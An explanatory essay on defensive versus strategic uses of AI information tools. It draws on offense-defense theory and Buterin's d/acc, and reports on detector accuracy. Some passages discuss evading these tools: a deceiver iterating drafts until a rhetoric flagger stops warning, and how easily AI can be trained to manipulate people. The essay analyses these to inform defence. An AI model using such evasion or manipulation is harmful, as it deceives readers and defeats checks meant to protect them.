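# Defensive versus strategic uses of AI information tools

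## What makes an information tool defensive?

An information tool is software that helps people find, check, weigh or share information, such as a search engine or a spam filter. Some researchers call these epistemic tools. Language models have widened the category because they can read a text, look up its sources and write an assessment of it, often for a few cents. People use information tools defensively, to keep others from fooling them, and strategically, to get ahead by learning something before a competitor does or by changing what a crowd believes. Some tools are better suited to defensive uses and others to strategic ones, and anyone who wants to build, fund or regulate defensive tools has to work out which are which.

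Manipulation detectors flag misleading rhetoric, synthetic images and audio, and groups of accounts that secretly act together. Provenance tools record where a picture or claim came from and how it has changed. Content Credentials attach a signed history to a media file, watermarks hide a signal in AI output so that software can recognize it later, and claim tracing follows a statement back through its citations. Community Notes lets users of the social network X add context to posts, and displays a note when raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Reliability trackers score public figures and organizations on whether their past statements proved accurate. Corrective chatbots take a person through the evidence against a false belief. Research and forecasting assistants serve whoever pays for them by gathering evidence and estimating what will happen next. *Design Sketches*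 (2025), from Forethought, a research group that works on the transition to advanced AI, proposes versions of several of these tools that would run across the whole web.

### The tool, the use and the effect

People arguing about these tools often confuse the software itself, what a particular person does with it, and what happens once many people have it. A reliability tracker illustrates the differences.

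Defensive use means using a tool to avoid deception, or to protect others from it, without making anyone else worse informed. For example, a retired teacher about to hand her savings to a fund manager might look up his record in a tracker of past claims, find that most of his forecasts failed, and keep her money. Strategic use means using a tool to gain an advantage over a rival, by knowing more than the rival or by shaping what others believe. A trader might use the same tracker this way, noticing that one company's announcements seldom come true and selling its shares before other investors catch on. This kind of use is plausible, since Forethought lists selling such assessments to finance companies, which would trade on them, as one way to get a tracker started.

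The software was the same in both cases. The trader told nobody anything false, but the use was still strategic, because the trader's better information came at the expense of whoever bought the shares.

Suppose next that every investor gets the tracker. The trader's edge disappears, since everyone now reads the same scores. Companies that break their promises meanwhile find it harder to raise money, which gives them a reason to promise less. Forethought expects most of the value of its proposed tools to come from this sort of change, and less from helping individual readers. It contrasts a high-honesty equilibrium, where most public statements are honest and people bother to investigate the exceptions, with a low-honesty one, where lying is unremarkable and goes unpunished. (An equilibrium here is a pattern that nobody gains by abandoning alone.)

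Wide adoption could also make the tool less useful. Speakers who know that software is scoring them may say only bland things or delete old claims that now look bad. Forethought anticipates both problems and suggests tracking deletions and who says anything interesting. So a tool can be harmless as software and serve the teacher well, but still have a disappointing effect once everyone writes with its scoring rule in mind.

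### The security dilemma and Jervis's two questions

The debate about AI borrows vocabulary from scholars of war, who faced a similar puzzle long ago. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of the security dilemma in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma is that many of the steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. Between the world wars, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any such navy could also raid coasts and cut off other countries' trade, whatever the British intended. In ordinary life, people can usually protect themselves without threatening others, for example by putting bars on their windows.

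Much protection against deception poses no threat to others. A reader who learns to recognize a doctored photograph, for example, takes nothing from other readers. But some protective tools can also be used against people. To find accounts that secretly act together, a platform or government has to monitor a great many accounts, and it could use the same tools to track critics.

Jervis argued that the severity of the security dilemma depends on two questions. One is whether attack or defense has the advantage, which later writers call the offense-defense balance. He split this question into two parts. If one side spends a dollar on forces that could attack, must the other spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset it? And with the forces each side already has, is it better to strike first?

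Whether an arms race escalates or dies down depends on whether defense costs less than offense. When defense is cheaper, a country can answer its neighbor's buildup with a smaller one, the neighbor responds with one smaller still, and spending settles. The equivalent comparison for information is between what it costs to make a falsehood believable and what it costs to expose it. The equivalent of striking first is spreading a false story that reaches its audience before any correction does. Forethought sees speed as a main advantage of AI-written notes, which could appear before a misleading post goes viral.

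Jervis's other question is whether an observer can tell offensive weapons and postures from defensive ones. If so, a state can arm for protection without alarming others, peaceful states can recognize one another, and a buildup of offensive weapons serves as a warning. States could also agree to ban weapons that help only attackers. Diplomats tried this between the world wars but disagreed over the definitions. The Spanish delegate, Salvador de Madariaga, argued that whether a weapon looks offensive depends on which end of it you face. Britain's foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that even when a border is unclear, some land plainly lies on one side or the other.

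Jervis leaned toward Simon's view, and his best criterion for telling defensive weapons from offensive ones was mobility. A fort can keep an enemy out but cannot occupy the enemy's land. Anti-aircraft missiles look just as defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without them to cover its advancing troops. Jervis also noted that aggressors want protection as much as anyone, as when criminals wear bulletproof vests.

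Mobility, which helps distinguish offensive from defensive weapons, is also quite a good test for information tools. A highlighter that marks loaded language in one reader's own browser is like a fort, because it affects only that reader. Software that labels other people's posts or pushes them down a feed is more like a mobile weapon, because it changes what others see. It may do so for excellent reasons, but its protective and manipulative uses can look alike from outside. Accurate information about the world is not inherently defensive either, since a propagandist needs it at least as much as the audience does.

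The two questions combine into four cases. The right-hand column restates each for information tools.

| Case | Among states, according to Jervis | With information tools |
|---|---|---|
| Offense has the edge; observers cannot tell the two apart | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states arm and strike like aggressors | Deceiving costs less than checking, and honest and dishonest groups use software that looks the same. Honest groups take up mass persuasion because they see no other protection |
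| Defense has the edge; observers cannot tell the two apart | The dilemma persists, but countries can often be safe at the same time | Checking costs less than deceiving, so people can protect themselves, though they still suspect one another's tools |
| Offense has the edge; observers can tell the two apart | No dilemma, but aggression remains possible and comes with warning | Everyone can recognize a protective tool, and deceivers can still get past it cheaply |
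| Defense has the edge; observers can tell the two apart | Doubly stable | Checking is cheap and visibly nothing more than checking. Honest people adopt the tool without alarming anyone |

Jervis thought most periods of history came closest to the case where defense has the advantage but looks like offense. His most instructive example is 1914, when Europe's leaders believed that attack had a large advantage and raced to mobilize. Trenches and machine guns then favored defenders, and Jervis argued that if the leaders had known this beforehand, Europe would have been in the doubly stable case. False beliefs about the balance between offense and defense can therefore do damage. A public convinced that nobody can tell real from fake may stop checking, however good the checking software has become.

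His ranking has had at least one challenge from within the theory. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. A strong defensive advantage is still best for both. The worst outcome comes at an intermediate offensive advantage, where states pay for heavy arms and still fight large wars. When offense dominates outright, wars are likelier but shorter and cheaper. If something similar holds for information, a partly defended platform, where deception succeeds only with great effort, could leave everyone worse off than one where people have stopped believing what they read, though nobody would want the second platform either.

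### Can anyone sort tools by type?

A skeptic can reject the attempt to classify tools as defensive. In *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000), Keir Lieber examined four military technologies: railroads, modern artillery and small arms, the tank, and nuclear weapons. He disputed the usual view that some of these favored attackers and others defenders, though he granted that technology occasionally tilts one way. He developed the case in *War and the Engineers*, which Damon Coletta of the US Air Force Academy reviewed in *Strategic Studies Quarterly*. As Coletta explains the argument, railroads and tanks made armies more mobile, and generals used mobility for defense as well as conquest. Firepower should have protected defenders, but attackers learned to use cover, and states with nuclear weapons could still resort to brinkmanship.

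A railroad can carry troops in both directions, and similarly, a language model that can write a persuasive correction can also write a persuasive lie. *You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses the literature on the offense-defense balance to argue against defensive accelerationism (d/acc), the program of speeding up technologies that favor defense. The writer argues that technologies have no built-in balance and that peace comes from statecraft, but thinks AI and biotechnology are partly exceptions, where some defensive acceleration is very promising if done carefully.

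*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (Glaser and Kaufmann, 1998) had already offered a way around the problem. It defined the balance as the ratio of the attacker's cost of taking territory to the cost of the defender's forces in place. Under this definition, analysts can assess tanks by how the ratio changes once both armies have them, without deciding whether tanks are offensive by nature.

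The same method works for information. The ratio is the cost of getting a tenth of an audience to believe a false claim, divided by what that audience's defenders spend. To use invented figures, if a deceiver needs $2 for each $1 of defense before a new tool arrives and $3 after both sides have it, the tool favors defense in that contest. If the figure instead drops to $1, the tool favors offense, even if its makers call it a safety product.

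The cost ratio also has weaknesses. In *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (2001), Sean Lynn-Jones reports complaints that it ignores how the two sides' choices interact and that it confuses the balance with power and skill. Skill matters a great deal with information tools. A detector is more useful in a newsroom with practiced fact-checkers than on the phone of someone who ignores its warnings, and the cost ratio will differ between them. Lynn-Jones sensibly concluded that scholars should stop looking for a single balance and accept that there are several, at different levels and between different pairs of rivals.

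Lieber's objection is strong against classifying software as defensive in advance, but much weaker against a measurement made in a particular setting. His other conclusion, that perceptions of the technological balance have little effect on the likelihood of war, matters less here because the question is who ends up deceived, not whether states fight. Coletta also faults him for separating equipment from the doctrine that governs its use. That separation is especially hard to defend for information tools, because a label's effect depends on whether it appears by default and who may appeal against it.

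### How the balance shifts as spending grows

Even if $3 million of attack just overcomes $1 million of defense, $6 million may not overcome $2 million. Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe showed why in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019). If a country builds a wall along half its border, the wall is nearly useless because an attacker can walk around it, so the second half adds far more protection than the first. Doubling both sides' budgets can therefore turn a losing defense into a winning one.

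Their clearest model concerns flaws in software. A program contains N undiscovered flaws. The attacker puts in enough effort to find A of them, the defender enough to find D, and the defender repairs whatever the defender finds. Each searches at random, so the attacker's finds overlap with the defender's only by chance. As long as neither A nor D exceeds N, the attacker can expect to end up with

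A × (N − D) / N

usable flaws. Let N be 10 and let both sides always spend the same. At one unit of effort each, the attacker expects 0.9 usable flaws. At five units the number reaches its peak of 2.5, at eight it has fallen to 1.6, and at ten it is zero. More spending on both sides first helps the attacker, who keeps turning up flaws the defender has missed. Later it helps the defender, who has found nearly everything there was to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they got the same pattern from a model of a ground invasion, where the border has only so many places to break through. They expected AI to matter partly for this reason, since better AI in effect raises the investment of both sides at once.

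Two of the model's assumptions need checking before anyone applies it to deception. The first is that no new flaws appear, but a deceiver can always make up another false claim. The second is that a flaw is useless to the attacker once both sides have found it, but a false post with a correction underneath may still persuade some of its readers.

However, only a limited number of posts reach a large audience on a given day, and defenders might cover those. Forethought estimated in December 2025 that an AI-written note on a short post would cost roughly 1 to 10 cents, which is trivial when thousands of people read it. Marking up everything that one person reads would cost far more per reader. At five model calls per sentence and 1,000 tokens (fragments of words) per call, an hour's reading would use about 3 million tokens and cost at least $1, perhaps tens or hundreds of dollars. Defenders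 can therefore cover widely read posts well before they can cover everything people read privately, though falling prices would bring the latter closer. Until then, extra spending by both sides may continue to help whoever is doing the deceiving.

### Five tests

For most tools, nobody has measured a cost ratio, so we have to judge whether a tool is defensive by features that someone can check. Five questions cover these features.

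1. Does the benefit survive rivals having the tool? This is the adoption test.
2. Does the tool still work when its code and data are public? A good lock holds even if the burglar owns the blueprint. A detector that relies on a secret list of suspicious phrases fails on the day the list leaks, and until then outsiders cannot check whom it flags.
3. Can the people it affects see it and switch it off? Jervis observed that weapons which depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and he connected this with laws against carrying concealed weapons. A highlighter that its user installed passes easily. A hidden adjustment to what a million people see does not.
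4. Does it give attackers useful feedback? Forethought's proposed highlighter has a writing mode that helps authors tighten their reasoning. A dishonest author could run a draft through it again and again, until the misleading passage no longer sets off a warning.
5. How much harm follows if someone captures it? A group captures a tool when it gains control over the verdicts, whether by buying the owner, pressing the staff or packing the ratings with its own people. The harm grows with the number of people who rely on the tool, so a default label on a huge platform has more to lose than a browser add-on with a thousand users, even if the label does more good.

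The answers can pull apart. Publishing a detector's code lets critics audit it, and it also gives attackers a private copy to practice on.

### The adoption test in numbers

The adoption test is the easiest to put into arithmetic. Suppose a tool gives its owner protection worth p and an advantage worth a at a rival's expense. If only one of them has the tool, the owner gains p + a and the rival loses a. If both have it, each gains a and loses a, leaving p. Each then keeps p / (p + a) of the benefit of being the only owner.

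Here are two tools with invented numbers, each worth 5 to someone who is the only owner.

| Who has the tool | Your result when p = 4, a = 1 | Your result when p = 1, a = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Only you | 5 | 5 |
| You and your rival | 4 | 1 |
| Only your rival | −1 | −4 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

With p = 4 and a = 1, 80% of the benefit remains after the rival adopts the tool, compared with 20% when p = 1 and a = 4. A sole owner cannot tell these cases apart, which is one reason early users' enthusiasm is poor evidence that a tool is defensive.

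If each copy costs 2, buying is still worthwhile whatever the rival does, because owning the tool improves your position by p + a, or 5. When both buy the protective tool, each ends up with 2, which is better than if neither had bought it. When both buy the other tool, each ends up at −1, which is worse than if neither had bought it, but neither will give it up alone because that would leave it at −4. This second case is a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player's best move leads to a result that both dislike. Jervis used the game to analyze arms races.

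Jervis also found a real instance in a 1903 British army memorandum, which considered building a railway toward Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one as well. If both built, the advantages would cancel, and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for no gain. The memorandum favored building anyway, because letting Russia build alone would be much worse. In the terms used here, p was zero and none of the advantage survived adoption. Jervis pointed out that the memorandum never mentioned the possibility that neither side might build.

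The arithmetic assumes that both sides use the tool equally well, so their advantages cancel, but a rival with more computing power or better data may keep an edge for years. It also treats protection as fixed, though it can change as a tool spreads. If wide use of reliability trackers made liars more cautious, p might rise from 4 to 6, and everyone would do better than the first lone user did. But p would shrink if deceivers learned to evade the tracker.

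The sum also leaves out everyone outside the contest. Two political parties with equally good persuasion software may exactly cancel each other's advantage, while the voters they both tried to persuade end up worse informed than before.

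## How does defensive accelerationism classify information defense?

Defensive accelerationism grew out of an older idea called differential technology development. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in the early 2000s that even if nobody can stop a dangerous technology for good, people may be able to delay it and speed up whatever protects against it. In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues at Oxford named three kinds of technology worth speeding up. Safety technologies make the risky technology less harmful, defensive technologies make everyone else less vulnerable to it, and substitutes provide the same benefit at lower risk. For a coal-fired power station, these might be a filter in the chimney, a sea wall and a solar farm, respectively. For AI-written text, they might be a watermark in the model's output, a note correcting a false post, and an assistant that shows its sources in place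 of one that doesn't.

Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who created the Ethereum blockchain, took up the idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and called his version d/acc. A month earlier, the investor Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto for faster technological progress. Buterin shared his enthusiasm but thought that chasing profit alone would not produce the technologies people most need.

His main addition was a political argument that where defense is easy, people can govern themselves without a strong ruler to protect them. Mountains, along with good politics, helped Switzerland leave much of its power to its cantons, whereas the open steppes of Eurasia produced conquerors. Good defensive technology would work like mountains. For example, the better the tools for spotting scams and telling misinformation from truth, the less people would need to fight over censorship.

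### The chart

Buterin divided defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits, and split each in two. The table combines the examples from his essay and from a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice and runs a podcast.

| World | Category | Threats | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atoms | Physical defense (large scale) | War, broken supply chains | Satellite internet, local solar power |
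| Atoms | Bio defense (small scale) | Pandemics, engineered viruses | Air filters, wastewater monitoring, open-source vaccines |
| Bits | Cyber defense | Hackers, floods of junk traffic | Digital signatures, hardened operating systems |
| Bits | Info defense | Scams, fakes, misinformation | Community Notes, prediction markets, scam warnings in crypto wallets |

Buterin divides defense in the world of atoms into two categories by size. He divides defense in the world of bits by how hard it is "to agree, in principle, who the attacker is", rather than by whether the attack targets computers or minds. If someone empties your crypto wallet, or floods a website with traffic until it fails, reasonable people agree about who is in the wrong, so protection against such attacks is cyber defense. Info defense covers the cases where they disagree. Buterin told 80,000 Hours that he may be the only person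 who draws the line this way.

The words "in principle" matter because the police may never learn who emptied the wallet, even though everyone agrees that the thief attacked the owner. Readers of a disputed post about a war can see who wrote it and still disagree about whether the author attacked anyone.

### Why info defense is the hardest category to define

A defensive tool protects people from attackers. If information defense consists of the cases where people disagree about who the attackers are, they will also disagree about which of its tools are defensive. For example, one side in a war may see software that labels posts about the war as protection, while the other sees it as an attack. Air filters don't have this problem because people agree that viruses are harmful.

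Buterin's general description of an attack does not help classify information defense. He wrote that to attack people is to do things that go against their interests and that they feel the need to react to. By that standard, a reporter who exposes a fraudulent company has attacked it. Asking whether anyone ends up worse informed handles this case better, because the reporter's readers know more than before, but someone still has to judge whether the story is true.

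Buterin acknowledged that any sorting of technologies into offensive and defensive would be imperfect. He compared "defense" with "freedom", a word people find useful even though they argue about whether taxes reduce freedom, and concluded that "ambiguity at the edges" does not discredit the principle. That is a fair answer for most of the chart, but info defense is defined by disagreement about who the attackers are, so the ambiguity affects the whole category.

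Buterin thinks people disagree less about scams than about political controversies, but more than about hacking. MetaMask, a popular crypto wallet, blocks its users from visiting known scam sites, which few people would object to. But Buterin told 80,000 Hours that some Bitcoin enthusiasts would proudly call Ethereum a scam and him a scammer, so a wallet that blocked sites based on their opinion would block his own project.

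The two kinds of digital defense, cyber and info, also need different evidence. Engineers can often prove mathematically that a cyber defense does what it should. A digital signature, for instance, shows that a message came from the holder of a particular key. Nobody can prove mathematically that a post is misleading, so Buterin called info defense more collective because it has to draw on the judgment of a large and sophisticated group of people.

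### Defense without a trusted authority

Buterin's second criterion is that info defense must work without a trusted authority, so he rejects appointing someone to decide who is attacking when people disagree. He told 80,000 Hours that the usual defenses against misinformation assume an authority that knows what is true and imposes its view on everyone, and that people have often declared something to be misinformation that later proved correct. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he gave the example of the World Health Organization, which went years without acknowledging that Covid spreads through the air.

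Buterin's favorite example is Community Notes. X's published algorithm chooses which notes to display based on users' ratings, so no employee has to decide whether a post is false. He described a post in which the novelist Stephen King said Covid was killing more than 1,000 people a day. A note pointed out that the figure was for a month. The correction was awkward for people on one side of the Covid debate, but it won wide approval because it stuck to a fact anyone could check.

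Central censorship fails the criterion. If a ministry orders platforms to delete false posts, the public has to trust the ministry's judgment, even if every deletion is correct. A platform's own moderation also fails when outsiders cannot see its rules.

Info defense asks crowds to call posts misleading, a negative judgment that Buterin himself considers socially very hard for them to make. He had advised Gitcoin Grants, a program that funds Ethereum projects according to how many people donate to each. After some of the largest sums went to Twitter influencers, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's funding, and many participants hated the idea. He concluded that decentralized groups handle negative judgments much worse than positive ones, and that even very democratic organizations often leave such decisions to a central board. Community Notes avoids part of this difficulty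 by adding context to a post instead of removing it.

Buterin also approves of some tools that involve an authority. MetaMask compiles its own list of scam sites, and he wants such protection built into wallets and browsers by default. He compared the ideal protector to a defense lawyer, meaning a company that fights for its users because its income depends on their long-term satisfaction. A weaker criterion would fit these examples better, namely that people may rely on an authority as long as they can see what it does and replace it. That would still rule out state censorship, since citizens cannot switch censors the way MetaMask users can switch wallets if they dislike its warnings.

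In 2026 Buterin began using the term "sanctuary technologies". Bankless (2026), a crypto news outlet, quoted him as wanting tools that withstand outside pressure and "create digital islands of stability in a chaotic era". According to Blockchain Commons, a group that works on open digital infrastructure, his examples include Community Notes, the messaging app Signal, AI models that people run on their own machines, and the satellite network Starlink. The group objected that a single corporation owns Starlink. The same objection applies to Community Notes. Anyone can inspect the algorithm, but X decides whether to keep showing the notes, and readers who leave X lose them.

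### Survive and thrive

Some of the tools on Buterin's list don't protect anyone from an attacker. He conceded in 2023 that critics could fairly accuse him of "shoehorning" them into a theory of defense. His example was Polis, software that helps a community deliberate by having participants vote on one another's short statements. An algorithm similar to the one behind Community Notes then finds points that otherwise opposed groups agree on. Buterin called this "democracy acceleration", since it helps well-meaning people reach a consensus. The category had widened further by November 2024, when the summary of his Ethereum conference talk *The d/acc Vision* listed "public epistemics" (how a society comes to know things) alongside bio defense and crypto security.

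*d/acc: one year later* addressed the problem by adding another axis to the chart, running from "survive" to "thrive". Tools at the survive end help people withstand threats, and those at the thrive end help them do things they could not do before. Buterin argued that the same science often serves both purposes. Solar panels, for instance, make clean growth cheaper and keep a village running when the grid fails.

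For information tools, position on the survive–thrive axis depends mostly on how far participants can trust each other. Buterin placed Community Notes in highly adversarial settings and Polis in reasonably cooperative ones, while noting that very similar ideas lie behind both. So the method of looking for agreement among opponents applies across the axis, though Polis itself sits toward the thrive end.

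Buterin, by contrast, put prediction markets at both the cooperative and hostile ends. In these markets, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price serves as an estimate of its probability. A cooperative group might use one to judge which of two plans is likelier to work. In a hostile setting, a market helps because anyone trying to distort the estimate has to bet money and will probably lose it. Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that begins with markets giving a 60% chance of at least 10,000 cases, a signal to take this outbreak more seriously than the usual false alarms. He admits that most markets attract too little trading to be reliable and suggests having AIs trade in them. Markets are also strategic tools because they pay people for knowing something before others do.

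Vitalik Buterin sees Community Notes and prediction markets as complementary. Consensus on a note takes time, and during the war in Gaza some notes appeared about a day after false posts had spread, when readers had already made up their minds. He has suggested giving more weight to raters whose early votes match the consensus two days later, which would give Community Notes a little of a market's speed.

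A cooperative tool may also come under attack once its results are worth money. Gitcoin's formula, which Buterin helped to develop, adds matching money from a common pool to people's donations. In its original form, two donors who colluded could put in enormous sums and take nearly the whole pool. Buterin's fix was to cap the matching money that any one pair of donors can generate. An attacker with k accounts controls k(k − 1)/2 pairs. If the cap is $10 a pair, 10 fake accounts backing a sham project can take at most $450, and 100 accounts at most $49,500. The damage still grows roughly with the square of the number of accounts, but the organizers know the limit in advance. Buterin wants researchers to work out similar limits for Community Notes, so that a platform could say how much harm a given number of captured accounts can do.

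### Relabeling, funding and time

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, praised Buterin's essay for combining ideas that people usually think are in tension. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Buterin for 80,000 Hours, noted that both Andreessen and a prominent account warning of extinction from AI had shared it approvingly.

The broad appeal of d/acc also makes it easy for people to claim that they are following it. Wiblin suggested that people might use d/acc as an excuse to shut down whatever others are building. Buterin replied that builders were just as likely to abuse it by calling their own version of a technology the defensive one. He had already seen this in Ethereum, where the response to his blog posts was perhaps 10% changed behavior and 90% people redescribing what they were already doing. He agreed that good ideas need enforcement by people who care about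 the goal, but said that this is true of any ideology.

That reply is correct but understates the problem for d/acc. Anyone can measure whether an air filter makes the air cleaner, but the builder of an information defense can choose whom to call the attacker. For example, a government that wants to silence critics can describe its censors as protecting the public from lies. The authority criterion is therefore more useful against relabeling than the attacker criterion, because outsiders can check who makes the decisions even when they disagree about the truth.

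Critics also asked who would pay for this work. Buterin conceded in 2025 that avoiding central control rules out many ordinary business models. Protective information tools are especially hard to fund because few people will pay to make the public harder to fool, whereas a hedge fund will pay for knowledge its rivals lack. One of his answers is deep funding, in which jurors answer small comparative questions, such as whether project A or project B contributed more to project C. Competing AI models fill in the thousands of comparisons that jurors never see, and the system gives weight to the models that best match the jurors' answers.

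The criticism Buterin found most compelling came from people worried about AI safety. They said defensive technologies may be a fine fifty-year project, but superintelligence might arrive in five years. In 2024 he replied that his own estimates ranged from five years to five hundred, so work on all of these horizons made sense. In 2025 he also described the regulation he would support if time were short. He would start with legal liability for the people who use, deploy and develop AI, and perhaps for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks. If that were not enough, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. For example, industrial AI chips could stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies. He called both measures stopgaps that would allow more time to develop defensive technology.

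Time is less of a concern for information tools than for vaccines, because people can write the software in weeks and Community Notes is already running. Winning public trust takes longer. Buterin's example of a legal shortcut, Taiwan's experiments with liability for false advertising, fits poorly with his own criterion, because a court or agency must decide which advertisements are false.

### Does AI favor offense?

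Wei Dai, a computer scientist known for early work on digital money, liked Buterin's framework but thought AI might favor offense by nature. He argued that if AI speeds up research in every field, it will speed up the fields where attack is easier than defense, and one such field could be enough for catastrophe. Buterin replied that defense in one domain can make up for weakness in another. Cannons made castles obsolete, but he doubts that warfare as a whole favors attackers more now than it did a thousand years ago. He added that mature technology might reasonably favor defense, but sudden advances before then could tempt people to attack.

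The claim about compensation is the weak part of his reply. Secure computers do not help someone who has caught an engineered virus, and a perfect spam filter does not protect voters from a politician's lies. Defense in one domain helps with another only when an attack has to pass through both domains.

Buterin's case is much stronger for software, where defenders eventually win in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model because they have found nearly every flaw. He thinks developers with AI bug finders could reach that point before they even publish their code. But Wiblin pointed out that this works because programmers can change code almost at will. People can't do the same with their minds, so a weakness that an AI discovers in human judgment may be permanent.

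In a related argument, Dai says that training an AI to manipulate people is fairly simple, because the trainer can observe whether they clicked, bought or voted as intended. Training one to protect people from manipulation is harder, because the trainer needs to know which attempts at persuasion are legitimate, and people dispute that. Again, the defender has trouble identifying the attacker, which is a reason to expect info defense to be among the domains where offense has the edge.

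Buterin's response is to put software between people and whatever might deceive them. Rabby, another crypto wallet, warns users who are about to send money to an unfamiliar address and simulates transactions to show what they would do. Buterin expects AI assistants to extend such checks to everything people do online. This would protect people without changing how they think, but anyone who wanted to influence them would then have reason to try to control the assistant. The assistant would also need a standard for judging political claims, which it couldn't check by simulating a transaction.

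### Making honesty pay

Another approach is to change what speakers gain by deceiving. Forethought thinks this could move a society from the low-honesty equilibrium to the high-honesty one. It compares lying with corruption, where a bribe is risky when most officials are honest but unremarkable when most are not.

An invented example shows how checking tools could move a society between general honesty and general lying. Suppose public figures make 1,000 statements a week, and fact-checkers can investigate 100 of them and are good at picking out the lies. A lie gains the speaker 3 points, and being exposed loses them 10. If 50 statements are lies, the checkers catch them all and liars lose more than they gain. If 800 are lies, each liar has a one in eight chance of exposure and an expected loss of only 1.25 points, so lying is worthwhile. The tipping point is about 333 lies. Below that number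 liars have reason to stop, and above it honest speakers have reason to start lying, so both general honesty and general lying sustain themselves.

If AI doubles the number of checks to 200, the tipping point rises to 667, which makes an honest society more secure. A society where everyone lies doesn't change, because each liar still expects to lose only 2 for a gain of 3. Once checkers can investigate more than 300 statements, lying is no longer worthwhile even when everyone else does it, so universal lying can't last. A moderately good checking tool might therefore seem useless in a dishonest society until it crosses that threshold. AI also makes statements easier to produce, and with 10,000 a week the checkers would need to investigate more than 3,000.

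The example optimistically keeps the penalty for exposure at 10 even where people care little about lies. If the penalty were only 2, lying would still be worthwhile even when the checkers caught everyone, and extra checking would achieve nothing until audiences began to care. Exposure also does little to deter anonymous accounts, which have little reputation to lose, and Forethought limits its picture of an honest society to speakers who are not anonymous. Forethought also expects unreliable sources to attack the ratings and perhaps set up rival ones. It is optimistic because new technology unsettles old habits, so good tools may have unusual influence if they arrive early. It thinks the stakes include whether unscrupulous people can gain power by manipulating opinion and whether a society notices that it is drifting toward catastrophe.

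Buterin and Forethought support many of the same tools for different purposes. Buterin wants to protect people without giving a central authority the power to judge what is true, while Forethought wants to make deception less worthwhile for the speaker. Forethought's argument doesn't require anyone to identify an attacker, but it does require verdicts that damage a liar's reputation, which again raises the question of who issues them. Forethought suggests publishing the scoring method and, on controversial subjects, letting users choose which sources to trust. This would answer Buterin's objection to a central authority but weaken the penalty for lying, because a politician whose supporters choose friendly sources would lose credibility only with opponents. Notes that need approval from both sides can provide a shared verdict without a central authority, but only on lies that both sides are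 willing to recognize.

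## Is manipulation detection easier to use for protection than for attack?

A manipulation detector automatically scores a text, a picture or a group of accounts and flags anything above a threshold its operator chooses. Unlike Community Notes, it doesn't need opposing sides to agree, so it can cover far more than volunteers could, but whoever runs it also decides what counts as manipulation.

### How the detectors work

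Forethought proposes a rhetoric flagger that would run wherever people read or write. In an invented example, a news story says "Scientists have proved that the new bus lanes are killing local shops" and links to a study. The software would go through five steps.

1. Split the sentence into claims, including implied ones. These are that shops are closing, that bus lanes are the cause, and that scientists have established this.
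2. Fetch the study and find the relevant passage. It covers 12 shops on one street, whose takings fell 4% during six months of roadworks.
3. Run classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories. "Proved" misrepresents the source, and "killing" is loaded language. Other classifiers would look for selective quotation, insinuation or misleading statistics.
4. Rate how serious each fault is. The misused study matters more, because the whole story depends on it.
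5. Choose what to show. The reader might see a highlight over "proved" with a one-line explanation, and nothing over "killing" if the page already has three warnings of that sort.

Developers train synthetic-media detectors on genuine and AI-made images, video and audio until they can tell the two apart. Some detectors pick up patterns that image generators leave when they enlarge a small grid of numbers into a full picture. Another approach uses a general vision model to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then trains a simple classifier on the lists. A few detectors measure how closely a generator can rebuild a picture, because generators tend to rebuild AI-made pictures more faithfully than photographs. All of these methods look for traces of AI in the file and don't check whether the event in the picture took place, so a genuine photo with a false caption passes.

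Software that looks for accounts secretly acting together doesn't need to judge whether any single post is true. It searches for features that independent accounts rarely share, such as opening in the same week, using the same obscure hashtag or appearing under the same posts. It links accounts that have several of these features in common, and staff then examine the groups. For example, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two sets of accounts on X, one attacking American tariffs and the other falsely claiming that ChatGPT had leaked its users' data. (PRC stands for the People's Republic of China.) Accounts from both sets quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours of each other. All the accounts that quoted it looked fake. They had opened in late 2025 and had few or no followers, and X had apparently suspended them independently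 of OpenAI.

### How often they are right

Researchers usually grade synthetic-media detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine item. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

Image detectors that do very well in the laboratory can do poorly on other pictures. *LAION-Mobile* (von Stryk and Keuper, 2026) retested twelve detectors, most of which had scored 0.99 or more in the papers that introduced them. On a 2026 collection of real and AI-made pictures, the best scored 0.624 and five did worse than chance.

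They also ran the detectors on 9,115 genuine smartphone photos to see how many would be wrongly flagged. The number depends on the threshold, which they set where a detector's false-alarm rate equals the share of fakes it misses. They set it once using fakes from an older type of image generator and once using the 2026 collection. The table shows four of the twelve detectors.

| Detector | AUC in its own paper | AUC on 2026 pictures | Real phone photos flagged, threshold from older fakes | Real phone photos flagged, threshold from 2026 fakes |
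|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnivFD | 1.000 | 0.600 | 0.2% | 39.1% |
| AEROBLADE | 0.940 | 0.587 | 94.6% | 51.5% |
| CNNDetection | 1.000 | 0.471 | 10.5% | 17.4% |
| Effort | 1.000 | 0.457 | 3.6% | 91.3% |

UnivFD raises few false alarms at the older threshold, but it also catches almost no modern fakes. CNNDetection has the lowest false-alarm rate of the twelve detectors at the newer threshold, but it is worse than guessing at telling real from fake. The photos came almost entirely from phones sold before 2021, so the results are weak evidence about current phones, whose software alters pictures much more heavily.

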